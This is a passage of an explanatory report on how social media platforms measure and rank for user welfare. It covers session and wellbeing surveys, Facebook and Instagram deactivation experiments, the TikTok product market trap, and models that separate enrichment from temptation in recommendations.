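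The company still decides what users can request. Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that Instagram's tool did not let people ask for more posts from accounts they follow, which is one of the clearest preferences a user can express. Meta does not appear to have published figures on how many people use the new tools or who they are. Some workshop participants expected such assistants to overcome the low use of controls, but others doubted that people who ignore a simple button would write full sentences. Without usage data, a platform can treat each request as good evidence about the person who made it but weak evidence about everyone else.

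### Asking about the whole session

Session surveys can detect problems that build up over many items. In 2023, YouTube asked users, "Which of the following have you experienced on your YouTube homepage today?" The options included too many clickbait videos and too few videos from new topics or channels. Other platforms ask users about their previous session when they next open the app, which gives them time to reflect.

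A survey shown at the start of the next session reaches only people who come back. In Kleinberg's model, a user whose feed becomes too moreish quits the platform entirely, so the survey would miss her. Average satisfaction among respondents could even rise because the least satisfied users had left. A platform can reduce this bias by also surveying people who have stopped using it, although many of them won't reply.

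Survey answers about a whole session are also hard to trace to a cause. If a user rates an evening of 39 clips as a waste of time, the rating doesn't show which clips were to blame, or whether they would have been happy with fewer of them. The answers are therefore more useful for judging features such as autoplay, or the overall mix of content, than for ranking individual clips.

### Surveys of recent experience

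User-level surveys cover a longer period. Meta's "tracking reach of integrity problems survey" asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced bullying, misinformation, nudity and other problems in the past seven days. Such surveys can catch harms that automated classifiers miss, such as a seemingly harmless message that may be frightening because it comes from a former partner. They can also measure separately how common and how serious a harm is. In 2020, Instagram found that recent product changes had reduced the reported severity of bullying but not its prevalence.

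Outsiders can run similar surveys without a platform's permission. The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California, follows a nationally representative American panel of 1,965 people. It covers two bad experiences and two good ones on each platform:

- something that affected the person negatively
- content the person considered bad for the world
- something useful the person learned
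- a meaningful connection with another person or a community

The index allows comparisons between companies and over time, which a company's own survey rarely does, but it is too coarse for judging individual product changes. If 10% of the panel uses a platform, about 200 people can report on it, and a reported rate of 10% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Platforms also attract different kinds of people, so a higher rate of bad experiences on one platform does not prove that its recommender is worse.

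All these surveys rely on memory and on a shared understanding of the question. *How accurate are survey responses on social media and politics*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, recommends that questions about political activity explain what counts as a post "about politics" and offer answer options that cover very active users. Questions about bullying or useful information probably need similar definitions.

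General satisfaction is harder to change than specific experiences. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. An internal document described such measures of satisfaction as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Very large changes may have clearer effects. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, has said that satisfaction drops sharply on a chronological feed (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He had an interest in making this claim, since Australia was considering whether to make platforms offer such a feed.

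One platform summed up the workshop's experience as "a narrow scope works". For example, companies can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers and see the change in survey answers. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general wellbeing.

### Wellbeing scales

Psychologists have standard questions for measuring how people's lives are going. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, used several of them in an experiment on leaving Facebook. Participants rated themselves from 1 ("not a very happy person") to 7 ("a very happy person") and said how far they agreed that "During the past 4 weeks, I was satisfied with my life". The researchers also sent daily text messages with questions such as "How lonely are you feeling right now". The text messages come closer to the hedonist's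 idea of welfare than the life satisfaction question, which requires an overall judgement.

A good scale needs reliability, meaning that it gives consistent results when the underlying condition is the same. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, combined three questions about "how much of the time during the past four weeks" people had felt happy, depressed or anxious. They reversed the scores for the two negative emotions and averaged all three. One common measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which rises when answers to different questions agree. For k questions on the same scale with an average correlation of r, it is

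α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With three questions and an average correlation of 0.56, alpha is 1.68 / 2.12, or about 0.79, which is the value the researchers found among Facebook users. By convention, an alpha above about 0.7 is acceptable. Alpha measures only how closely answers to the different questions agree, not whether they are stable over time. A scale could also have a high alpha while leaving out learning, friendship or other parts of welfare.

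A short scale is easy to administer, but its scores also reflect everything else in a person's life, including work, illness and elections. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Only very large tests can detect effects of that size, so a null result from an ordinary test is weak evidence that a change did no harm.

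### Paying people to leave

Heavy users may differ from light users in many ways, so comparing their wellbeing does not show how a platform affects them. Deactivation experiments avoid this problem by paying a randomly chosen group to leave the platform.

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and their co-authors recruited 2,743 people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day. They asked everyone for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then randomly assigned the 61% who would accept less than $102 either to receive $102 for deactivating or to serve as controls. The 2025 study used a similar design before the 2020 presidential election. One group received $150 to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the controls received $25 to leave for only the first week. Paying the controls to leave briefly made the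 two groups' experiences more alike and reduced the risk that people would report feeling better just because they knew they were in a study.

| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,661 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Extra time away compared with controls | 4 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Change in wellbeing index (standard deviations) | +0.09 | +0.060 | +0.041 |

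All three effects favour leaving, but they are small. The Facebook effect in 2020 would move a typical person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile of emotional state. For comparison, psychological treatments improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average. The Instagram result is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they tested. Exploratory analysis found a larger Instagram effect, 0.111, among women aged 18 to 24, and a larger Facebook effect among people over 35.

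In the 2018 experiment, the effect of leaving Facebook on welfare depended on the measure used. Life satisfaction rose by 0.12 standard deviations, but people's text-message reports of how they felt from moment to moment did not change significantly. Leaving also lowered an index of news knowledge by 0.19 standard deviations, which someone who holds an objective-list theory of welfare might count as a loss, and reduced political polarisation by 0.16. About 80% of those who left said it had been good for them. Several weeks later, the group that had left was still using the Facebook app about 11 minutes a day less than the controls, a reduction of 22%.

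Random assignment was worth the expense because, in the 2018 data, the simple correlation between Facebook use and wellbeing suggested an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations, well over twice the experimental estimate.

The experiments also have drawbacks. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited in 2020 completed the study, and those willing to leave a platform for $25 a week may not be typical. The results also depend on what people do instead. Phone tracking in 2020 showed that about three-quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps, so the experiments compared Instagram mainly with apps such as TikTok and YouTube rather than with time offline. Smaller studies can detect only large effects. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), which applied the method to AI, recruited 625 people to detect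 effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, five times the Facebook effect found in 2020.

The largest limitation for recommender designers is that deactivation removes the whole product. A user might benefit from her friends' posts and lose about as much from a feed she finds hard to stop scrolling. Leaving would then hardly change her wellbeing, although a better ranking could improve it considerably. People also often want to give up only part of a product. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) gives the example of users who want to scroll the news feed less but keep posting in a university group.

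### Paying for a product one wishes did not exist

Economists often measure the value of a free product by asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up. The 2018 experiment asked each person for the minimum they would accept to leave Facebook, then revealed an offer that the computer had already drawn. If the offer exceeded the minimum, the person left and received the full offer. Otherwise, they stayed without payment. This encouraged honest answers, because naming too high a figure risked missing a good offer and naming too low a figure risked having to leave for too little. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) describes a cheaper version for Instagram, in which only one respondent in 100 had a chance of a real payment.

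In 2018 the median user wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, and the average was $180. Multiplied by 172 million American users, that average implies a benefit of $31 billion. But people who had spent four weeks away then asked for up to 14% less to stay away for another four, which suggests that the amounts they first asked for partly reflected habit or a mistaken idea of life without Facebook. They still wanted substantial payments, even though most of them had said the break was good for them. Allcott and colleagues leave open whether the payments people ask for or their survey answers better measure welfare.

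*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to reconcile the two. In an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, TikTok users valued four weeks of access at $55 on average if everyone else kept using it, and at $39 if fewer people on campus did. Yet users would pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for the whole campus, themselves included. Across all students, including those who did not use TikTok, the average was $43.

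Both answers can be rational. Let zero represent a student's welfare when nobody on campus has TikTok, u her welfare when she and the others use it, and n her welfare when the others use it and she does not. Then

value of her own access = u − n

value of TikTok's presence on campus = u

If we treat the users' averages as one student's answers, u is −$24 and u − n is $55, so n is −$79. TikTok makes her worse off by $24, but being the only one without it would make her worse off by $79. She would therefore pay to stay on it, even though she wishes it would disappear. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. The trap requires no lapse of self-control, unlike the moreish feed in Kleinberg's model.

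The most common reason students gave for using a platform they wished did not exist was fear of missing out. Among these students, about three-quarters of Instagram users and a third of TikTok users gave this reason, according to Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism. The researchers also asked about digital maps to check whether students simply disliked technology. Only 4% of map users would have preferred a world without digital maps, while 57% of Instagram users would have preferred a world without Instagram.

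The finding undermines willingness to pay as a measure of welfare, because a company can raise it by making life worse for non-users. Suppose a new feature shuts non-users out of campus events and lowers n from −$79 to −$99. The value of access rises from $55 to $75, although no user is better off. Retention would probably rise for the same reason. The deactivation experiments have a related limitation, since participants left while their friends stayed. The benefits could be larger if everyone left together.

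The exact figures are uncertain. College students may be unusually sensitive to what their peers do, and a four-week campus shutdown differs from a world without TikTok. Some students may also have been willing to pay for the shutdown because they thought it would help their classmates, in which case the $24 overstates the harm to themselves.

### Matching the instrument to the decision

The table links each instrument to the levels at which a metric can serve as an objective, from a term in the value model to a company goal.

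| Instrument | Decisions it can support | Decisions it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Item-level survey | Ranking one item above another, through a predicted answer in the value model | How long a session should last |
| User control | Following one user's request; demoting items that many people reject | Choosing a default for people who never touch the settings |
| Session survey | Launching a feature that changes the mix of items or the length of sessions | Ranking individual items; judging the effect on people who have left |
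| Survey of specific experiences | Launch tests and yearly goals for a particular harm or benefit; comparing platforms, with the Neely index | Proving that a recommender caused the difference between two platforms |
| Wellbeing scale | Company goals and long holdout tests of major changes | Routine launches |
| Deactivation experiment | Advising individuals on taking a break; checking a platform's overall effect on its users | Choosing between two ranking formulas |
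| Willingness to pay for one's own access | Estimating demand while other people stay on the platform | Deciding whether the platform makes its users better off |
| Willingness to pay for a collective shutdown | Public policy on features that penalise non-users | Ranking or launch decisions |

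## Estimating the welfare value of each item

A platform that collects a few thousand survey answers a day still has to rank every video for every user, including videos that nobody has rated. It needs a model that turns sparse measurements into a score for each user-item pair. The score can go into the value model or serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. Designers have four main ways to estimate this score, and each depends on a different assumption.

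| Method | Starting material | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Survey prediction | Answers to item-level surveys, plus the log | People who answer resemble similar people who don't, and their answers reflect welfare |
| Anchor signal | Many logged behaviours, one of them trusted | The trusted behaviour reveals value almost without error, and designers know what leads people to it |
| Return visits | The timing of each user's visits and the content of each session | Valuable sessions bring people back over a longer period than merely moreish ones |
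| Language-model rating | The item itself and a description of what the user wants | An item's content shows whether it is good for the user, and the model judges it as she would |

### Predicting survey answers

YouTube has published work on this method since 2019. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the platform trains a neural network on the survey answers it receives, predicts how everyone else would have answered, and uses the predictions in ranking.

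Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a way to predict how users would answer a survey about a video. Facebook shows a one-question survey in a random sample of viewing sessions: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta converts the answers to match or no match. It then trains a small extra layer on top of its main ranking model, which predicts likes, shares, watch time and other behavior for every video. The layer learns which combinations of those predictions go with a good survey answer. Because the predictions exist for every user and video, the layer can score pairs for which Meta has no survey answer. Videos with a high score get a modest boost in the final ranking, and those with a low score move down.

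The model matched videos to users' interests more accurately than Meta's earlier rule of thumb. Precision, the share of videos labelled as a match that users agreed were a match, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of true matches that the model found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. In a live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The change in ratings shows that the model improved the answers it was trained to predict, but it is weaker evidence about welfare, because questions about single videos don't measure any harm from a long session.

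TikTok staff have used the same approach to avoid bad experiences. *USM* (2024) argues that recommenders tend to neglect negative feedback because it is scarce, and it uses in-feed surveys to train a model that predicts and limits unwelcome content.

All these models are biased by who chooses to answer. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, from Google, addresses this problem in a large commercial system. A common remedy is to weight each answer by one divided by the person's probability of responding. In the earlier example, where 10% of the people who liked a clip respond and 5% of the others do, weights of 10 and 20 would restore the true balance. But the platform doesn't know who liked the clip, so it has to estimate response rates from observable traits such as age, country and how often people use the app. If people who liked the clip are more likely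 to respond than otherwise similar people who didn't, the bias remains.

Predictions are also weak for individuals. One platform told Cunningham's workshop that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variance (0.2 squared). The rest comes from things the models miss and from noise in the answers, such as the user's mood.

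A weak prediction can still improve a ranking. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.2 picks the better-rated of two random videos 56% of the time, only slightly better than chance. But a recommender chooses from many candidates. The video with the highest prediction out of 100 would get an answer 0.5 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.5 for a perfect predictor. The gain is smaller when earlier stages have already removed the worst candidates.

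Several platforms found that a model's accuracy could also differ between subjects, such as cats and politics, so a platform may need extra surveys on subjects where its model does badly. These surveys may be worthwhile for politics. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% during a 15-day test.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

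Surveys are unnecessary if some existing behaviour reveals what people value. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) applied this idea to Twitter notifications that recommend tweets. They treated whether a user values a notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable and estimated the probability of a yes from everything the user does. To link the hidden variable to the data, they used one behaviour, clicking "See less often", as an anchor and assumed that nobody clicks it on a notification they value.

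Under that assumption, for any behaviour b,

P(not valued | b) = P(anchor | b) / P(anchor | not valued, b)

Suppose users click "See less often" on 2% of the notifications they don't value. If they click it on only 0.1% of the notifications whose tweet they retweeted, then 5% (0.1/2) of those notifications were unwanted, and a retweet implies a 95% probability that the user valued the notification.

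The denominator causes most of the difficulty, because it can depend on the behaviour. People often open a notification to find out whether they want it, and only then ask to see less. Suppose the anchor rate among opened notifications is 1.5%. Dividing by 2% suggests that 75% were unwanted. But if people click "see less" on 5% of the unwanted notifications they open, the correct figure is 30%.

Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with data from millions of users. They represented the links between behaviours as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Without arrows from clicking and opening to "See less often", the model estimated only a 0.316 probability that a user valued a notification they clicked, below the 0.5 assumed for notifications in general. Adding the arrows raised the estimate to 0.652. The corrected model gave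 0.772 for watching a video, 0.836 for following a link and 0.932 for replying, with likes and retweets higher still. It also accounted for combinations of behaviours that fixed weights would miss. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there (0.906), but weaker evidence if the user was already in the app (0.641).

The method needs three conditions on the anchor:

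- It must carry information about value whatever else the user did.
- It must not cause any of the other behaviours, which is plausible if it is normally the last thing a user does with an item.
- Once a user has clicked it, the behaviours that led to it must tell us nothing more about value.

The researchers also needed to know how often people open notifications they do and don't value. They estimated this by comparing notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this a rough heuristic. If the algorithm had simply learned to attract clicks, the method would wrongly count some of those clicks as signs of value.

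Milli and colleagues checked whether the ordering of behaviours looked sensible, but not whether the estimates predicted survey answers. The high figure for replies is one reason to doubt the estimates, since Epstein and colleagues later found that people's replies on X did not match their stated values. Changing the anchor to "likes", for example, wouldn't necessarily help, because people also "like" tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. The choice of anchor also determines what counts as value. The user with the long evening might never have clicked "See less often" on any of the clips, in which case the method would detect little wrong with them.

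### Inferring value from return visits

Whether a user returns the next day may be a better indicator of welfare than how long she stays in one session. But people also return to things they regret, so *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses the timing of returns to separate those driven by impulse from those driven by usefulness. It assumes that a tempting session creates an urge to return that fades quickly, while a useful session has a weaker but longer-lasting effect.

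Their model is a Hawkes process, a way of describing events that make further events more likely. At time t, the user's rate of visits is

rate(t) = μ + Σ_s [ m_s β₁ e^(−β₁(t − s)) + w_s β₂ e^(−β₂(t − s)) ]

The sum covers all past sessions, each at its time s, and μ is the base rate of visits. The quantities m_s and w_s measure how moreish and how useful a session was, each as the average number of extra visits that effect directly triggers. The two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, where β₁ > β₂.

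Suppose a purely moreish session and a purely useful one each trigger 0.4 extra visits. With time measured in days and the values from the researchers' simulations, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, the moreish session adds 1.6 to the daily rate of visits right afterwards and the useful one adds 0.4. A day later, the moreish session adds only 0.03 and the useful one 0.15. The timing of the extra visits therefore shows which kind of session it was, even though the total is the same.

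The model describes each item by a list of known features and gives each user two sets of weights on those features, one for moreishness and one for usefulness. It finds the weights that make the observed visit times most likely, then ranks items by usefulness alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this recovers the correct weights if the two effects fade at different rates, the user's sessions cover varied enough content, and what the platform shows does not depend on when the user previously visited. Real recommenders often break the last condition because they react to each visit.

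The tests used only synthetic data generated from the same model. Ranking by estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible score. Ranking by the sum of moreishness and usefulness, which stood in for engagement, lost almost half of that score when the two were even slightly opposed. The model could not separate the two effects when they faded equally fast.

The amount of data needed is a practical obstacle. The test of fading rates used about a million sessions from one simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many. The researchers suggest pooling users who behave alike, which makes the estimates less personalised.

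The model also leaves out long-term addiction, so a habit that brings someone back for months would look like a lasting benefit. The product market trap, in which students stay on TikTok because everyone else does, would also look like a benefit.

Researchers can ask users directly whether they expect to return. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users of a large social media platform how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected about 64,000 answers in 18 countries. Adding these answers to a model that already used engagement history raised its accuracy in predicting who would return the next day from 78% to 83%. Answers to "worth your time" and interest-match surveys made no significant difference.

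That result makes it harder to treat retention as welfare. Asking users whether a video was worth their time comes closest to asking for a reflective judgement, yet their answers added almost no information about who would return the next day. A user who expects to return against her better judgement can also truthfully answer "very likely".

Bakhshi and colleagues turned the answers into a score for every pair of user and video with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. They adjusted the ranking only where the prediction was fairly confident. Videos with a probability above 0.76 got a fixed boost, and those below 0.38 got a penalty that grew as the probability fell. In a 14-day test, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and reports of content fell by 1.4%, while sessions per user rose by only 0.03%.

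### Rating content with language models

The first three methods learn from people's reactions, so they have the least data on new or rarely shown items. A language model can rate a post from its content before anyone has seen it, which helps with exposure bias.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into two steps. A language model labels the basic values that each post expresses, as in Epstein's audit of X. Weights, which users can choose or the system can learn, then determine how much each value raises or lowers the post's score. If a user gives caring a weight of 2 and power a weight of −1, a post labelled 3 for caring and 1 for power scores 6 − 1 = 5.

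This design needs only one set of labels for all users, but it is less suitable when people read the same post differently. *Whose Values?* (2025), which covered only American content, found that people agreed more with a language model personalised to them than with the unpersonalised model, other people or even a consensus of human labels. A single label per post therefore loses information, but personal labels require a separate judgement for each user.

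Rating posts with a large language model can take too long for a live feed. The system in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviews a user about the feed she wants, then uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to rate posts against her answers. Rating takes several minutes, mostly because the model first checks every post for relevance. The researchers suggest finding relevant posts by comparing numerical summaries, as X's retrieval model does, and training smaller models to rank them.

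The interviews also influenced what people asked for. Participants often repeated the language model's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. This saved effort and may have helped people express wishes they already had, but it also means their stated preferences came partly from the model.

A language model can read a post accurately and still misjudge its value to a particular user. For example, it can recognize that a guitar lesson is clear and well paced, but the lesson contains no information about whether the user sold her guitar last month or needs to sleep.

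### Enrichment and temptation

A welfare score for each item is not enough to decide what to recommend, because users may turn down the items that are best for them. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) gives the example of one author who kept their first Netflix DVD, the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, for four months and returned it unwatched. The author later watched the film on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

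Their model gives every item two values for each user. Enrichment, u, is what the user really wants from the item, on whichever definition of welfare the designer prefers. Temptation, v, is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score,

choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to enrichment at the moment of choice. One of her options always lies outside the platform, such as another app, a book or sleep. The recommender's goal is to maximise the enrichment of what she ends up doing, on or off the platform.

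Suppose λ is 0.25, so that temptation counts three times as much as enrichment. The platform offers a documentary, a clip, and something in between, such as an entertaining science programme. The user's outside option is a mildly tempting game.

| Option | Enrichment u | Temptation v | Choice score | Result if it is the only recommendation | Enrichment received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | She plays the game | 3 |
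| Clip | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | She watches the clip | 2 |
| Middle item | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | She watches the middle item | 6 |
| Game (outside option) | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | – | – |

The middle item is the best single recommendation. Recommending the most enriching item is no better than recommending nothing, since she plays the game either way. If the platform shows all three items, she picks the clip and gets 2. Adding the clip leaves her 4 points worse off, whereas in standard models of choice an extra option can't hurt because the user can ignore it.

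Now suppose she would otherwise study for an exam, with u = 9 and v = 1. Studying has a choice score of only 3, so she would choose any of the three items instead. She would get 8 from the documentary, 6 from the middle item and 2 from the clip. The best policy is to recommend nothing, because then she studies and gets 9.

A platform doesn't know exactly what a user would otherwise do, so it has to work with probabilities. Anwar and colleagues assume that the choice scores of outside options follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. For an item with choice score C, the expected enrichment is

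P × u + (1 − P) × average enrichment of outside options, with P = Φ((C − m)/s)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, so P is the probability that she accepts the item. If outside options have an average enrichment of 3, with m = 4.5 and s = 1, she accepts the documentary 16% of the time, the middle item 93% and the clip 98%. The expected enrichment is 3.8, 5.8 and 2.0 respectively.

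The recommended policy is greedy, meaning that in each round the platform shows the available item with the highest expected enrichment for that round. Anwar and colleagues prove that this is optimal over any number of rounds if the platform knows everything except which outside option is currently available. Showing one item is enough because the user always picks the option with the highest choice score, so the rest of a list makes no difference. The proof also shows that moving a better item earlier never lowers the total. The proof assumes that tastes are stable and that each item is available only until the user consumes it.

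#### Separating the two values

Clicks and ratings both mix enrichment with temptation. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it, because rating involves more reflection. If the weight on enrichment is 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings, the clip has a choice score of 6.5 and a rating score of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5. A platform that knew both scores and both weights could solve the two equations and recover u = 2 and v = 8.

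In practice, the platform observes only which option the user chose, and it must also estimate the weights. The paper's algorithm describes users and items by short lists of numbers. It adjusts these numbers to reduce two kinds of error together: wrong rating predictions, and cases where an option the user passed over has a higher estimated choice score than the one she chose. It also estimates the mean and spread of the outside options' choice scores from how often users leave.

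A recommender can't learn from clicks how enriching its users' outside options are, so the proposal is to use short surveys about what people do elsewhere. The proposal also assumes that an outside option's enrichment is independent of its choice score. This is hard to defend, since enrichment is part of the choice score.

#### Simulated users and MovieLens

Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with 250 items and 100 outside options to compare the greedy policy with rankings by enrichment alone, temptation alone, predicted ratings and predicted clicks. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each algorithm chose 15 items per round for 50 rounds. The greedy policy gave users the most enrichment whether the platform's items were better or worse than the outside options on average, and whether the algorithm knew the true values or had to estimate them.

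Which of the other policies did better depended on what else users could do. When the outside options were tempting but poor, ranking by clicks or temptation beat ranking by ratings or enrichment because it kept people away from something worse. Ranking by ratings or clicks made users worse off when the outside options were more enriching than the platform, because it drew them away from those options. So even a perfect measure of each item's welfare value can produce bad recommendations if the platform ignores what else the user might do.

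The researchers also used data from the film-rating site MovieLens, which contain 32 million ratings but no record of what the site recommended. They inferred a sequence of choices from the times of the ratings and treated films outside their sample as outside options. They assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment, fitted their model to the data, and simulated 50 rounds of film choices. The greedy policy again beat ranking by ratings and ranking by clicks.

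The MovieLens test uses real films and ratings, but Anwar and colleagues treated the fitted values as the truth, so they tested the policy under its own assumptions. No real user chose between the recommendations. The researchers also limit the model to services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch. In a feed of short posts, seeing an item is almost the same as consuming it.

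### When to recommend nothing

The exam example suggests that a recommender should sometimes stay out of the way. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, turn this into a rule for apps that suggest restaurants, museums and other outings. A bad suggestion is costly there, because a user who drives across town for a disappointing meal can't get the time back. They define net utility as the benefit of the activity minus the cost of getting there, and propose two tests:

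- **Probability of benefit:** recommend a place only if the probability that its net utility is at least zero exceeds a threshold.
- **Expected regret:** recommend a place only if the user can expect to lose no more than a set amount compared with her best available option.

The app ranks whatever passes the test in the usual way. If nothing passes, it abstains and lets the user choose for herself.

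Uğurel and Yabe tried the rules on 250 simulated travellers in a grid-shaped city. They let the recommenders learn for 59 days and measured the results on the sixtieth.

| Policy | Average net utility | Trips with negative net utility | Suggestions withheld | Users worse off than with their own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% | – |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 39.7% |
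| At least 60% probability of benefit | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% | 32.2% |
| Limit on expected regret | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% | 27.8% |

The standard recommender harmed nearly as many users as it helped (43.8%). The regret rule cut the share harmed by about a fifth and closed roughly half the gap in average utility between the standard recommender and one that knew every user's preferences. Requiring a 90% probability of benefit was too cautious, because the app then never made a suggestion and users missed the ones that would have helped them.

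The first test compares an item with zero, so a documentary with an enrichment of 8 would pass even when the user would otherwise study. The regret test handles that case better, but it compares an item with the best option available rather than the one she would actually take. In the game example, the best option is the documentary, so a strict limit on regret would rule out the middle item. The app would recommend the documentary, and she would play the game. A rule for tempting content should therefore compare each item with what the user is likely to do without it.

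Uğurel and Yabe acknowledge that nobody has validated their travellers' preferences against individual behaviour, and all of the travellers go by car. Abstention is probably harder to apply to video. A travel app can estimate the length of a drive, but a video service rarely has information about whether a viewer would otherwise study, sleep or open a rival app. Viewers could provide some of it, for instance by setting a bedtime after which the next clip no longer plays automatically.

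## Combining several objectives in one ranking score

A platform that can predict clicks, survey answers and regret for every video still has to put the videos in one order. The usual method is scalarisation, which turns several objectives into a single number, most often by a weighted sum:

score(i) = w₁f₁(i) + w₂f₂(i) + … + w_d f_d(i)

Here f_k(i) is the k-th prediction for item i, and w_k is its weight. X's value model and a formula from leaked TikTok documents both have this form. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes the TikTok formula, which adds up predictions of likes, comments, plays and playing time. Staff like such sums because they can see what each weight does and adjust it.

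### Reversing an order with one weight

This example uses three of the videos from earlier, with some new invented predictions. The survey score is the probability that the user would call the video worth her time, and regret is the probability that she would later wish she had skipped it. In this example, the survey score has a weight of 1, regret has a weight of −1, and the designer can vary only the weight on clicks, w.

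| Video | Probability of a click | Survey score | Probability of regret | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streamed quarrel | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25w − 0.20 |
| News summary | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20w + 0.50 |
| Guitar lesson | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10w + 0.85 |

| Weight on clicks | Quarrel | News | Guitar | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.80 | 4.50 | 2.85 | Quarrel, news, guitar |
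| 10 | 2.30 | 2.50 | 1.85 | News, quarrel, guitar |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.35 | News, guitar, quarrel |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 | Guitar, news, quarrel |

The order changes at weights of 14, 7 and 3.5, and after the third change it is completely reversed, although the predictions stayed the same. Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling all of them doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged.

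The formula's structure also affects the ranking, because it gives the guitar lesson full credit for a survey score that the lesson can earn only if the user clicks. Multiplying the survey and regret terms by the probability of a click would fix that, but the news summary would then outrank the guitar lesson at every positive weight on clicks. In the first section, the guitar lesson ranked higher in a similar comparison because it was worth three times as much as the news summary. A yes-or-no survey shrinks that difference because users can rate both videos "worth your time".

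### Calibration and common scales

A weighted sum also needs calibrated predictions: about 10% of the videos with a predicted click probability of 10% should get a click. Suppose the click model's predictions are all twice as high as they should be. A designer who sets w to 10 then gets the order for a weight of 20, with the quarrel first. She can correct this uniform error by halving the weight, but that won't work if the model overestimates clicks only on quarrels. The usual remedy is to compare predictions with outcomes on data not used for training, then fit a curve that converts each prediction into the observed rate. This is harder for regret because the outcomes come from survey answers, which are scarce.

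Common accuracy tests can miss the problem. AUC, for example, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model can get a perfect AUC even if every probability it predicts is double what it should be.

Calibrated predictions may still have different units. In the code that X published in August 2026, a like had a weight of 0.5 and each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. Rare actions need large weights to have much effect, and a report had a weight of −234. The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer rather than counts of past actions, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, a popular claim that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces to the report weight. If a viewer had a 10%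 chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the predicted like added 0.05 to the score and the predicted report subtracted about 0.023.

Designers can put predictions on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. However, this gives a noisy prediction as much influence as a reliable one. Milli, Pierson and Garg derive a better rule for a simple case in which two items compete for one user and the prediction errors are independent:

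best weight on behaviour k ∝ VF_k / σ_k²

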